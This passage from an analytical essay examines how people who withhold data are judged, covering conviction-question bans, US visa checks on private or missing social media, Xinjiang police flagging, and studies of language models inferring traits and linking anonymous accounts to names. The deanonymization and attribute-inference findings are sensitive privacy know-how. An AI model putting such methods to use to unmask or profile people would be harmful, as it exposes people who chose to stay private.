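How much harm this does, and to whom, depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have a conviction, and an employer rejects the 200 its software rates most likely to have one.

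| Quality of the prediction | Rejected with a conviction | Rejected without one | Not rejected despite a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Fairly good | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 0 |

For every person with a conviction whom the ban protects, the software rejects someone without a conviction. As its predictions improve, the software rejects fewer people without convictions and more of the people the ban is meant to protect. If its predictions were perfect, the ban's only effect would be to hide from rejected applicants why they were rejected.

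Auditors could look for this by sending software the kind of paired applications that Agan and Starr sent to employers. They could also compare the scores of people with sealed records to those of similar people who never had a record. If the scores differ, something in the remaining data is acting as a proxy for the record.

### One person's blank and everyone's

None of these studies measures what happens to someone who opts out alone. A ban hides every applicant's record, so an employer can learn nothing from a missing record and relies on the group average instead. When withholding is a personal choice, people with good records have a reason to disclose them, so employers can come to treat a missing record as a bad sign.

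Suppose that 25 people in one group of 100 applicants have a conviction, and 6 in another group of 100 do. Suppose also that four-fifths of the applicants with clean records choose to prove it.

| Chance that an applicant with a blank has a conviction | Group with 25 convictions | Group with 6 convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's record is visible | 25% | 6% |
| Most clean applicants show theirs | 63% | 24% |

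A private person with a clean record is much better off under the ban. Employers' exaggerated guesses can hurt that person even under a ban, but nothing in the experiments suggests that employers guess more accurately about people who refuse. The protection also depends on other applicants staying silent. A law that only stops employers from asking does not by itself stop applicants from volunteering that they have no convictions. If enough of them did, the outcomes in the top row of the table would start to resemble those in the bottom row.

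The studies suggest that neutral treatment can still disadvantage some people. Protected User Consent removes the penalty for missing data, but it judges a person who opts out by base features alone, just as an accurate statistical discriminator does. If those features include race, or a neighbourhood that is closely correlated with it, a careful and honest person from a group with a bad average can opt out without penalty and still do worse than a similar person from another group.

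Refusing also does more harm to applicants from a group under suspicion. In the example, an employer who sees an applicant's clean record puts the chance of a conviction at zero, but if the applicant declines to show it, the employer's estimate is 63% in one group and 24% in the other. Wozniak's results also suggest this, since the workers who gained most from a chance to prove themselves were the ones employers had most misjudged. An equal right to keep a record private is worth less to these workers, because using it leaves them with a larger false suspicion to overcome.

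## No visible online presence: employers, visa officers and police

An official may become suspicious of an applicant if a search finds no social media accounts, even though a clean criminal record check helps the applicant.

The State Department's *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025) is the clearest written instruction to treat a missing online presence as a possible warning sign. The department sent this cable to all US embassies and consulates on 30 May 2025. It covered anyone who wanted a temporary visa to go to Harvard, including tourists and guest speakers. Consular officers had to search for everything about the applicant online and consider whether "the lack of any online presence", or accounts set to private, might reflect "evasiveness" and cast doubt on the applicant's credibility.

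NAFSA (2025), an association of international educators, noted that the department had not verified the leaked text. It also cited a CNN report of 9 June that consulates had orders to resume normal processing for Harvard applicants. A later court filing makes the text more credible. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, refers to the cable by number and summarises the instruction in the same way, but does so while setting out the other side's allegations.

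On 18 June 2025 the State Department extended the checks to all foreign students and exchange visitors. The available text of its *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025) is a transcription of a copy that circulated among immigration lawyers. According to this text, officers "must consider" whether an applicant with a private account is being evasive. The wording is milder for applicants who seem to have no online presence. Local embassy staff, who know which sites people in the country use, can help officers judge whether these applicants are credible.

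The State Department then widened the checks with its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) and two public notices titled *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (March and September 2026).

| Date | Applicants added |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2025 | Anyone seeking a temporary visa to go to Harvard |
| 18 June 2025 | All students and exchange visitors |
| 15 December 2025 | Skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants |
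| 30 March 2026 | Fiancés, religious workers, some trainees and domestic workers, witnesses, informants and victims of crime |
| 1 October 2026 | Foreign journalists, some Canadian and Mexican professionals and the professionals' dependants |

The notices tell applicants to make their profiles public but don't explain what happens to those who refuse. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reports that the department did not say exactly how it would evaluate applicants' social media activity. The department says it uses one standard for all visa applicants, so officers may also be applying the reasoning in the June cable to journalists, but the notices don't confirm this.

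### A small doubt can be enough

Under both cables, an officer first decides whether the applicant otherwise qualifies, then temporarily refuses the visa during the online review. The opt-out penalty comes if the officer then refuses the visa under section 214(b) of US immigration law because the applicant has not credibly shown that they will do only what the visa allows. The temporary refusal is not an opt-out penalty, because applicants with public accounts face it too.

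In the May cable, the department told officers to refuse anyone about whom they were not "personally and completely satisfied". If a private account leaves an officer with a doubt, the officer therefore has to refuse the applicant outright, even without evidence against them and however small the risk.

Making an account public can also be risky. The June cable directs officers to look for hostility towards the US government, culture or "founding principles", as well as support for terrorism or antisemitic violence. They must also consider whether applicants with a history of political activism would continue it in the United States. Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, reports that the department revoked six foreigners' visas over comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. An applicant who has criticised the US government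 therefore has a reason to keep their accounts private, even if they intend to obey the visa's conditions.

### How common is the innocent explanation?

Many people have good reasons to be hard to find. The Identity Project's *US State Dept. says silence or anonymity on social media is suspicious* (2025) cites Saudi Arabia, where blasphemy and insulting the royal family can carry the death penalty. A Saudi dissident who makes an account public so that a US officer can see it also exposes it to the Saudi police. The March 2026 extension covers victims of crime, some of whom may be hiding from the person who harmed them.

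Having no accounts is also fairly ordinary. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 16% of American adults under 30 said they used no social media. The share among visa applicants may differ and will vary by country, so advice from local staff could prevent some mistakes. An officer in a capital city might find it odd that a 20-year-old has no accounts, while a colleague from the applicant's region knows several people like that.

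Vetting itself gives people an innocent reason to reduce their online presence. Three US labour unions that are suing the government surveyed their members, and the government's own brief cites the results. Of the 320 respondents who were not US citizens, 264 (83%) said they had changed their social media activity because of the alleged surveillance. Many said they feared attention from immigration authorities. The true share among all non-citizen members is probably lower, because people worried about surveillance were more likely to answer. Some of those who changed their activity will need new visas, and an officer could mistake their caution for evasiveness.

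Once the department asks every applicant to make their accounts public, a private account becomes stronger evidence than before. Most applicants want the visa enough to comply, so those whose accounts stay private are an unusual group, as in the theory of unraveling. Some have something to hide, but others object on principle, fear their own government or misunderstood the request.

Deceptive applicants can also easily get around the instruction by deleting damaging posts and then setting the account to public. Under the June cable, officers take screenshots in case relevant material later disappears, but these can't capture posts deleted before the officer looks. An applicant who has never had an account can't do anything comparable. If they open one the week before the interview, it will have no history and may look as if they created it for the officer.

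Officers can also mistake a public account for a hidden one. NDTV reported on an anonymous Reddit user whose visa officer said their Reddit account was not visible, although the user insisted it was public. The officer temporarily refused the visa and asked the applicant to make all their accounts public. The story rests on one unverified post, and the applicant had also failed to list the account on the visa form, which gave the officer a separate reason for concern.

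According to the department's June cable, many consulates have found posts showing that applicants had previously worked illegally in the United States. This is evidence that online searches can be useful, but it doesn't show that people with nothing visible online are more likely to break the rules. As with thin files, that depends on how much more common it is for dishonest applicants than honest ones to have no visible presence.

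The department may have the data to find out. In *Are AI Consular Officers in Our Future?*, Hopper, a retired consular officer, describes validation studies, which show how past visa recipients behaved after getting their visas. Such a study could compare students who had private accounts with those who had public ones. It would be best to study students who got their visas before the 2025 checks began, when officers were less likely to refuse anyone for having a private account. Later data would suffer from the selective labels problem.

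### What officers judge and what software does

As the June cable describes the review, a person decides what an empty search result means. The department assigns the review to the same officer who interviews the applicant. The officer uses search engines and databases such as LexisNexis, and other staff may run searches the officer can't. Managers are not allowed to set quotas for how many cases an officer finishes.

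Software may still influence what that person sees. Ahluwalia Law's *How AI Is Changing U.S. Visa Adjudication in 2026* lists tools that summarise documents and an experimental system that reviews decisions after officers have made them. It says there is no public evidence that AI approves or refuses visas by itself, but it is an advertisement for the firm and therefore a weak source. The unions allege that the government uses AI to monitor what foreigners post online. The government's lawyers respond that the unions have lumped together agencies that use different technologies for different purposes.

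Claims that AI already does more than this need checking. Hopper asked three chatbots whether AI could replace consular officers. The response from xAI's Grok was that one model could predict visa decisions with 90% accuracy. Hopper traced the figure to a man in Pakistan who had published an article about his own model.

A more realistic danger is that the department will one day train a model on its officers' decisions. Like a hiring model trained on past rejections, that model could repeat the officers' mistakes about missing data, but more consistently and without advice from local staff on whether being offline is normal in the applicant's town.

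### Refusals, lawsuits and the government's defence

The refusal rate for student visas reached 35% in 2025, the highest in a decade, and was as high as 84% for students from parts of Africa and South Asia, according to Axios' *What Texas has to lose as student visa denials climb* (2026). The figures come from Shorelight, a company that helps foreign students apply to US universities. They combine refusals for every reason, including doubts about money or plans to return home, so they can't show how many people were refused a visa over a private account.

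Another agency, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, handles applications for benefits such as work permits and naturalisation. It reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. The government's lawyers say the unions' complaint does not identify anyone who was denied a benefit as a result.

Courts have so far dealt mainly with who can sue. By 2019 the State Department required nearly all visa applicants to list every social media name they had used in the previous five years. The Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio* describes a challenge by two documentary film organisations, which argued that the rule deterred foreign film-makers from speaking freely online. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the case in June 2025 because the organisations had not shown that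 winning would repair the harm.

The unions have got further in court. On 1 October 2026, the day the checks began to apply to journalists, the judge ruled that the unions could sue and that the court could hear the case, but has not yet decided whether the policy is lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* summarises the unions' claims, including that the government violates the privacy of people already in the country by making them open their accounts to renew a visa and counting a refusal against them.

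The department publicly defends the vetting by saying that the burden of proof lies with the applicant. A spokesperson quoted in IANS's *US defends wider social media visa checks* (2026) said that the vetting "is about applicants demonstrating their eligibility" and repeated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's remark that a visa is "a privilege, not a right". In the June cable, the department adds that removing people from the country is slow and expensive, so officers need to find problems before applicants arrive.

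These are reasonable arguments for checking applicants carefully, but they don't show that an empty search result means anything. If it means nothing, refusing people because of it keeps out honest students and workers without making anyone safer.

### Employers who search and find nothing

In a 2018 survey of about 1,000 US hiring managers by the recruitment company CareerBuilder, 47% said they were less likely to interview someone they couldn't find online. 28% said they liked to gather more information before an interview, and 20% said they expected candidates to have an online presence. The first group passes over applicants for lack of evidence, as a lender might with a thin credit file, while only the second treats the absence itself as a fault.

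Managers may not act the way they say they do in surveys. In 2019 ResumeGo, a company that writes CVs, sent more than 24,000 fictitious applications to US employers and varied whether the applications linked to a profile on LinkedIn, a professional networking site.

| LinkedIn profile | Applications that led to an interview offer |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| Bare | 7.2% |
| Detailed | 13.5% |

A bare profile was no better than none, so an applicant gains little by opening an account and leaving it almost empty. The detailed profiles contained favourable information that the other applications lacked, and a strong reference letter might have had the same effect. Their higher rate therefore does not prove that employers distrust people without a profile. ResumeGo also sells help with job applications, so it has an interest in finding that presentation matters.

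Employers have more reason to be suspicious when they hire remotely, because some applicants are fake. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 discovered that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The operative had used a stolen US identity and an AI-altered photograph. KnowBe4 then published a list of warning signs, including contact details with no digital footprint. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that North Korean workers had used similar schemes to get jobs at more than 100 US companies.

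The warnings spread well beyond North Korea. Gartner, a research company, reported in 2025 that 6% of 3,000 job candidates admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them. It predicted that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. But most people who cheat in interviews are real people who may have normal online profiles, so searching for a profile would not catch them.

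Organised fraudsters can also acquire an online history. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. He warned that such applicants were taking over real people's dormant LinkedIn accounts. They may therefore appear to have a ten-year online history that an honest programmer who dislikes social media lacks.

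Many honest people have no LinkedIn profile. Only about 30% of US adults told Pew in 2023 that they used the site. The share must be much higher among programmers looking for remote work, so a missing profile is more unusual among them, but it is still weak evidence of fraud. Employers can check an applicant's identity more directly, without requiring an account, by talking with them live about past projects or by calling a former employer on a number the applicant did not supply.

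### Police and people who go quiet

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, have gone much further in treating missing data as suspicious. They use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official files on residents, most of whom belong to Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the system, reverse-engineered it and published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

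The platform flagged people who had stopped using a phone, and officials then had to investigate them. It also treated avoiding the neighbours or rarely using the front door as suspicious. Residents who kept using a phone could also attract attention, because the app listed 51 internet tools as grounds for suspicion, including many virtual private networks and the encrypted messaging service WhatsApp.

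People stop using a phone because they lose it, can't pay the bill, change their number or fall ill. This must happen to thousands of people every month in a region of more than 20 million, and very few of these cases can have anything to do with violence. Yet a person flagged by mistake could be detained, not just charged a higher price.

The app's code shows what the police looked for, but not how many people they detained for each reason. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and found that the system had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The list contains only people the authorities detained, so it can't show how often they investigated someone without detaining them.

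Investigators in democracies have also treated privacy tools as evidence. In France, prosecutors accused seven left-wing activists arrested in December 2020 of planning terrorist attacks. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, documented how investigators presented the defendants' use of encrypted messaging apps and the anonymous browser Tor as signs of a secret organisation. The court convicted all seven in 2023, but it had other evidence too, including experiments with explosives.

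Privacy tools differ greatly in how many ordinary people use them. WhatsApp has more than 3 billion users, so police learn almost nothing from finding it on a suspect's phone. Tor is much rarer, and finding it on a phone could slightly raise the odds that the owner wants to hide something from the police. But journalists and people avoiding advertisers use it too. Many legal systems limit what a court may infer when a suspect stays silent under questioning, but a suspect who encrypted their messages years earlier may not have that protection.

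Leaving a phone at home is even more ambiguous. In 2007 German police arrested Andrej Holm, a sociologist in Berlin, on suspicion of belonging to a militant group that set fire to vehicles. Part of the case was that Holm had met another suspect without bringing a mobile phone, which investigators regarded as conspiratorial. Holm spent about three weeks in custody. That October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice cancelled the arrest warrant, finding that the evidence did not support a strong suspicion of membership.

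## What can be inferred about someone who opts out

A decision-maker who finds no record of a person can try to infer what the record would have contained. Useful sources may include data about the person's friends, traces the person left for other purposes, and text and photographs that a language model can interpret.

Researchers can check a model's guess only if they know the right answer, so they rarely study people who left no data. Instead, they usually hide a fact that people shared and test whether a model can infer it. People who share freely are probably easier to predict than people who refuse, so most of the accuracy figures below are likely to be too high for someone who opts out.

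### What friends give away

Many social networks ask new members to upload their address books. If five members upload the same unknown phone number, the company learns that the number's owner exists and knows those five people. Friends often live near each other and resemble each other in age and politics, so what the five members say about themselves is also evidence about the number's owner. Researchers call the result a shadow profile.

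Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, tested whether the operator of a social network could infer which non-members know each other. They used Facebook friendships among students at five US universities, labelled some students as non-members and hid the links between them. For each pair of non-members who appeared in the same member's address book, their model predicted whether the two were friends. The predictions generally improved as more students joined and more members uploaded their contacts. The non-members were simulated, since every student in the data was really on Facebook.

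Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tried to predict sexual orientation using data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The researchers used account numbers to tell the order in which people had joined, so they could treat later members as non-users at an earlier date. In a simulation where 60% of people had joined and 90% of those had shared their contacts, the model correctly classified about 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend on the network. There were six categories, but heterosexual men made up about 47% of the people in the data, so choosing that category every time would have done almost as well.

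Accuracy also varied greatly between groups. In a separate test, the researchers hid some members' orientation and had the model predict it. When the model labelled a woman as interested only in women, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it identified only 2% to 4% of all the women in that group. As more members disclosed their orientation, predictions improved 12 times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men.

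In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) predicted where people lived before they joined Twitter. For each person, they guessed the most common city among friends who had already joined and shared their contacts. Half of the guesses were within 68.7 km of the truth, and 32% named the right city. Guesses based on random Twitter users had a median error of 6,308.9 km, but this baseline is easy to beat, because knowing someone's country would remove most of that error.

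Everyone in the study eventually joined Twitter. The researchers also identified each person's friends from the accounts that person mentioned in tweets, which a real non-user would never have written. In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia said a related study showed only that platforms could build shadow profiles, not that they do.

In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) used the posts of 927 Twitter users, and of the 15 people each user mentioned most, to estimate how often an ideal algorithm could guess a user's next word. With posts from an unlimited number of friends but none from the user, it could guess correctly at most about 61% of the time. Adding the user's own posts raised that limit to 64%, so friends' posts alone provided 95% of the achievable accuracy.

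But posts by random strangers gave a ceiling of 51%, because everyone uses common phrases and discusses the same news. Friends' posts raised the ceiling by about 10 points, and the user's own posts added another 3. Friends' posts therefore contained roughly three-quarters of what was predictable beyond ordinary language and current events. This is still a lot, but the study measured how predictable words were, not income or health, and its ceilings are theoretical limits that no model had reached. The users had all posted plenty, and the researchers set those posts aside for the test.

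### Traces left for another purpose

Someone who refuses one kind of tracking can still leave other traces. The German furniture shop used customers' devices and email providers to predict defaults, and car insurers have obtained driving scores for people who never joined a tracking programme.

Even the ads a person sees can reveal something about them. Facebook chooses ads partly by predicting who will respond, so the selection reflects what it has learned about each user. Anyone who can see the ads, such as the maker of a browser extension, can try to infer things about the user from them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tried this with about 435,000 ads shown to 891 Australian volunteers. They gave descriptions of the ads to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, and compared its guesses about the volunteers with their questionnaire answers.

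| Trait | Right, using the ads | Right, guessing at random in proportion to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 15% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% |
| Preferred party | 40% | 20% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 8% |

The employment result is weaker than it looks, because always choosing the most common answer would have been right 57% of the time. Guesses about age were off by less than one bracket on average. Guesses about income were off by 2.7 brackets on average, only slightly better than the 3.1 from always choosing the most common bracket.

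Newer models might infer some traits more accurately. On a sample of 100 short browsing sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got gender right 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5 got income right only 11% of the time, possibly because the ads contain little information about it.

When a volunteer answered "prefer not to say" about a trait, the researchers left that person out of the test for that trait. This was unavoidable because they had no answer to check, but it means the results exclude the people who chose to withhold that fact.

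### Reading a person from their writing

A language model can infer traits that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck on their commute waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual turn. Earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples to learn to infer each trait, but a general-purpose model can already recognise many such clues.

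Researchers gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess eight traits, including age, location and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 86% for location and 62.5% for income. After they used commercial software to remove explicit place names and similar details, it still got location right about 55% of the time.

The researchers, however, determined the correct answers by reading the same users' comments, and kept only the labels they were reasonably sure of. These covered 1,066 of the 4,160 possible facts, about a quarter, and only 40 users had a usable label for income. GPT-4 therefore agreed with careful human readers when the comments revealed something, but its accuracy on the remaining facts is unknown.

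In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex on the site, which gave the researchers better answers to check against. They removed comments that stated these facts directly. Their system, built on the older GPT-4o model, got sex right for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. The age result is more impressive because guessing would get sex right at least half the time.

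The system also identified the comments behind each guess, typically about 3% of the user's total. For the average user, who had written 450 comments, that would be about a dozen. Removing those comments reduced the system's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Someone who wants to hide a trait may therefore not need to delete every comment, though the remaining ones can contain other clues.

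Accuracy also depends on how specific the guess has to be. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested models on a sample of 50 tweets per user and reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek were less accurate at naming narrow occupations than broad ones.

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews evidence that models can infer location and economic status from ordinary photographs, and *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) combines clues from several photographs of a person's life. A friend can post such pictures, so someone with no account could still appear in them.

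### Connecting an anonymous account to a name

Some people write online without attaching their names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify them anyway. They took 987 people who had linked their LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their system then had to find each person's account among about 89,000.

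The system could leave an account unmatched when its confidence was low. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of facts such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The new system doesn't need such lists because a language model can pick out the relevant details from ordinary posts.

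People who publicly link their accounts may not have been trying to stay anonymous, so 45.1% is probably too high for people who are trying to. People who write more are also easier to match. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two artificial profiles and tried to match them. When 90% of the matches had to be correct, they succeeded for 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

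One test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. An AI agent examined 33 of the interviews and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had no official list to check against. Unlike someone who leaves a blank, each of these scientists had described their past research in some detail.

A search for someone who has no account can only fail or produce a false match. Suppose a hypothetical system finds the accounts of 45% of people who have one and wrongly assigns an account to 1% of people who have none. If 5,000 of 10,000 people have accounts, it makes 2,250 correct matches and 50 false ones. If only 100 have accounts, it makes 45 correct matches and 99 false ones. An employer who relied on the matches in the second case would mostly be judging people by what strangers had written.

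Lermen and colleagues estimate that a cautious system could avoid this. Even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, they estimate that the system could find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of those it reported would be correct. By their formula, that would require no more than about one false match per million profiles without a match. They tested 5,000 such profiles, far too few to establish a rate that low.

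*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that the newest models could sometimes identify who wrote a Reddit comment or peer review from that text alone. They also did well on private texts whose authorship had never been public, so they weren't just remembering the answers. Longer texts were easier to attribute. But when a detector had flagged a public peer review as AI-generated, the models named its author only 1% to 4% of the time. Having a chatbot write the text may therefore hide its author, at least from this method.

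Other studies set an easier task. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave models five possible authors to choose from for each paper, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Its results don't show how well the models would do with a longer list.

### Why one person's disclosure exposes others

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, writing in Communications of the ACM (2014), explain how people who volunteer information about themselves can expose people they have never met. In their example, the US retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. It looked for distinctive patterns in the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby registry, then searched for the same patterns among its other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who consent in effect decide for everyone else.

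Data from a small minority can be enough to make inferences about people who opt out. If 1,000 buyers of an unscented lotion reveal whether they are pregnant, a shop can estimate the share of pregnant buyers to within about 3 percentage points, whether it has 100,000 customers or 10 million. One more refusal barely changes the estimate. However, the estimate is only reliable for people who refuse if the volunteers resemble them. If pregnant women are more likely to volunteer, the shop will overestimate how many of the other buyers are pregnant.

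These spillovers also affect what people can charge for their data. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a company that buys data from people whose traits are correlated. Suppose Erik would want $100 to let a company learn some trait of his exactly, and proportionally less for a partial reduction in its uncertainty. Dana, whose trait has a correlation of ρ with his, has already sold her data. In a simple version of the model, her data removes a share ρ² of the uncertainty about Erik, so the least he would accept for his own data is

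$100 × (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation between Dana and Erik | Uncertainty about Erik that Dana's data removes | Least Erik would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $75 |
| 0.8 | 64% | $36 |
| 0.95 | 90% | $10 |

With a correlation of 0.8, Erik loses $64 worth of privacy through Dana's sale even if he refuses to sell. If he sells for $36, he gives up $100 worth and is still $64 worse off. Nobody has to compensate him for that loss. Once Erik sells, Dana has less privacy left to protect too, so the company could have offered her a lower price. With enough people like them, it can buy everyone's data for very little.

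A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't value their privacy. In the model, closing the data market can make people better off overall if some of them value privacy highly enough. The argument is strongest for traits that people share, such as where they live, and much weaker for behavior like hard braking, since Dana's driving may reveal almost nothing about Erik's.

### How wrong the guesses can be

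A lender or insurer usually wants to predict an outcome, such as a default or a crash, and an inferred trait may be only loosely related to it. Suppose a model's guess about a trait has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, and the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the guess has a correlation of 0.18 with the outcome and explains about 3% of its variation between people. Using the guess could still be profitable for an insurer with a million customers, because the errors mostly cancel out, but the insurer can infer very little from it about any one customer.

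Life outcomes are hard to predict even with excellent data. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams detailed data on more than 4,000 US families, collected from a child's birth onwards. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other outcomes. Explaining a fifth of the variation reduces the typical error by 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone. The study predates today's language models, which can draw on messier data, but no model can recover information that the data don't contain.

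When a person has left little evidence, a model has to rely more on assumptions about similar people, as a lender does with a thin credit file. Those assumptions may be stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined how chatbots represent users who never state their background, using small classifiers trained to detect what the chatbot had internally inferred about the user. For Google's Gemma, the classifier's accuracy for "asian" was 98.8% when the conversation contained stereotyped cues and 7.4% when it did not. The effect was weaker for Meta's Llama, where the label appeared in up to 24.6% of the conversations with such cues and in none without them.

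*DAIQ* (2025) found that models assigned demographic traits to people from questions that gave no explicit evidence of them. It warns that other software could store these guesses in profiles that "users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of". A person who withheld their age or ethnicity could then have a false one on file without knowing it.

A model may sound confident even when it is guessing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six leading models texts by writers whose ages were on record and who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. The models misjudged the ages, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how often this happens. But a decision-maker who asks a model to fill in a missing age will usually have no record to check the answer against.

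## Does strong inference make privacy protection self-defeating?

If a model can guess what a withheld record contains, and decision-makers distrust people who withhold records, refusing to share may seem pointless. The argument has three steps:

1. Side channels tell the decision-maker what the withheld record would have shown.
2. The decision-maker can see that the person withheld it, and takes this as a bad sign.
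3. The person who refuses therefore pays a penalty and hides nothing.

Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, reached a similar conclusion in 1998 without the first step. In a passage that Peppet quotes, he expected people to give up their privacy voluntarily, "making the legal protection of privacy futile". The law professor Jessica Litman, whom Peppet also cites, warned that once most people sign away their data, claiming privacy becomes unusual enough to reveal that a person has a secret. Strong inference would make this problem worse, because even people willing to accept the suspicion could no longer keep the secret.

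Each premise is true in some cases. Models can often infer where a person lives, but they did little better than chance at inferring income from the ads a person saw. US visa officers have orders to consider whether a private account is a warning sign. But a scoring model often can't distinguish a refusal from a record that never existed, and the German shoppers who blocked tracking were no worse risks than anyone else. A more serious problem for the argument is that its two premises weaken each other.

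### The better the guess, the less silence adds

If an insurer knew from other sources exactly how Ana drives, it would charge her the $700 she costs to insure whether or not she shared her data, so refusing would neither hide anything nor raise her premium. Refusing could be expensive if the insurer knew nothing about her driving, but it would keep that information private.

Dye's model covers the cases in between. A decision-maker judges a silent person to be kσ below the estimate it would otherwise make, where σ is how far the truth typically lies from that estimate. Better inference makes σ smaller. k depends on q, the chance that the person would be silent whatever their record showed, usually because they have no record. The table applies the model to a lender that rates applicants in points, using illustrative figures.

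| What the lender can infer | σ | q | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 10% | 9 points |
| Most of what the record would show | 4 points | 10% | 3.6 points |
| Most of what it would show, and who probably has one | 4 points | 2% | 6 points |
| Only who probably has one | 10 points | 2% | 15 points |

The calculation assumes that the trait and the lender's errors follow bell curves, that sharing is free, and that people who would stay silent in any case are average as a group. It also assumes that everyone else knows the lender's estimate and shares their record if it would improve their rating, and that the lender judges silence correctly.

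When inference reduces σ from 10 points to 4, the penalty for withholding the record falls in proportion, from 9 points to 3.6. But the applicant has also lost most of their privacy, because the lender now has a good idea of what the record contains.

Strong inference can help someone with a good record. Suppose an applicant deserves a rating 5 points above average but never shares records on principle. Without inference, the lender rates them 9 points below average, which is 14 points too low. With strong inference, the lender typically estimates 4.2 points above average, and the penalty reduces this to 0.6, which is 4.4 points too low.

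By contrast, an applicant who deserves a rating 15 points below average gets one 6 points better than they deserve by withholding their data, if the lender doesn't use inference. If the lender does, the applicant typically ends up 16.2 points below average, slightly worse than if they had disclosed. Most of that drop comes from what the lender has inferred rather than from the missing record.

Reducing σ from 10 points to 4 requires a model that explains 84% of the variation between people. In the study that asked 160 teams to predict the lives of US families, the best model explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades. A model that accurate would reduce σ only to 8.9 points and the penalty to 8. An applicant who withheld the record would receive nearly the full penalty but would still hide most of what the record would show.

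### Guessing who ought to have a record

Inference can also raise the penalty, because a decision-maker may predict that a record exists without knowing what is in it. An insurer may see that a customer's phone can run the tracking app, and a lender may learn that an applicant's employer pays wages by bank transfer. This makes an innocent explanation for the blank less likely, so q falls for that person. If q falls from 10% to 2% while σ stays at 10, the penalty rises from 9 points to 15, even though the lender has learned nothing about the applicant's reliability.

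The same inference makes other people without records look less suspicious. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants have no record, and a model sorts the 100 into two equal groups, one with a single person who has no record and the other with nine. The penalty for having no record becomes 15 points in the first group and about 7 in the second. Nine of the ten are better off than before, but the tenth, perhaps a well-paid engineer who has never owned a smartphone, is much worse off.

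If the lender gets better at both kinds of inference, the penalty is 6 points, still less than with no inference. For the penalty to return to 9 points with σ at 4, the lender would have to believe that only about one such applicant in 500 had no record. Inference therefore can't easily both expose the secret and increase the penalty.

### Why favourable guesses may not help

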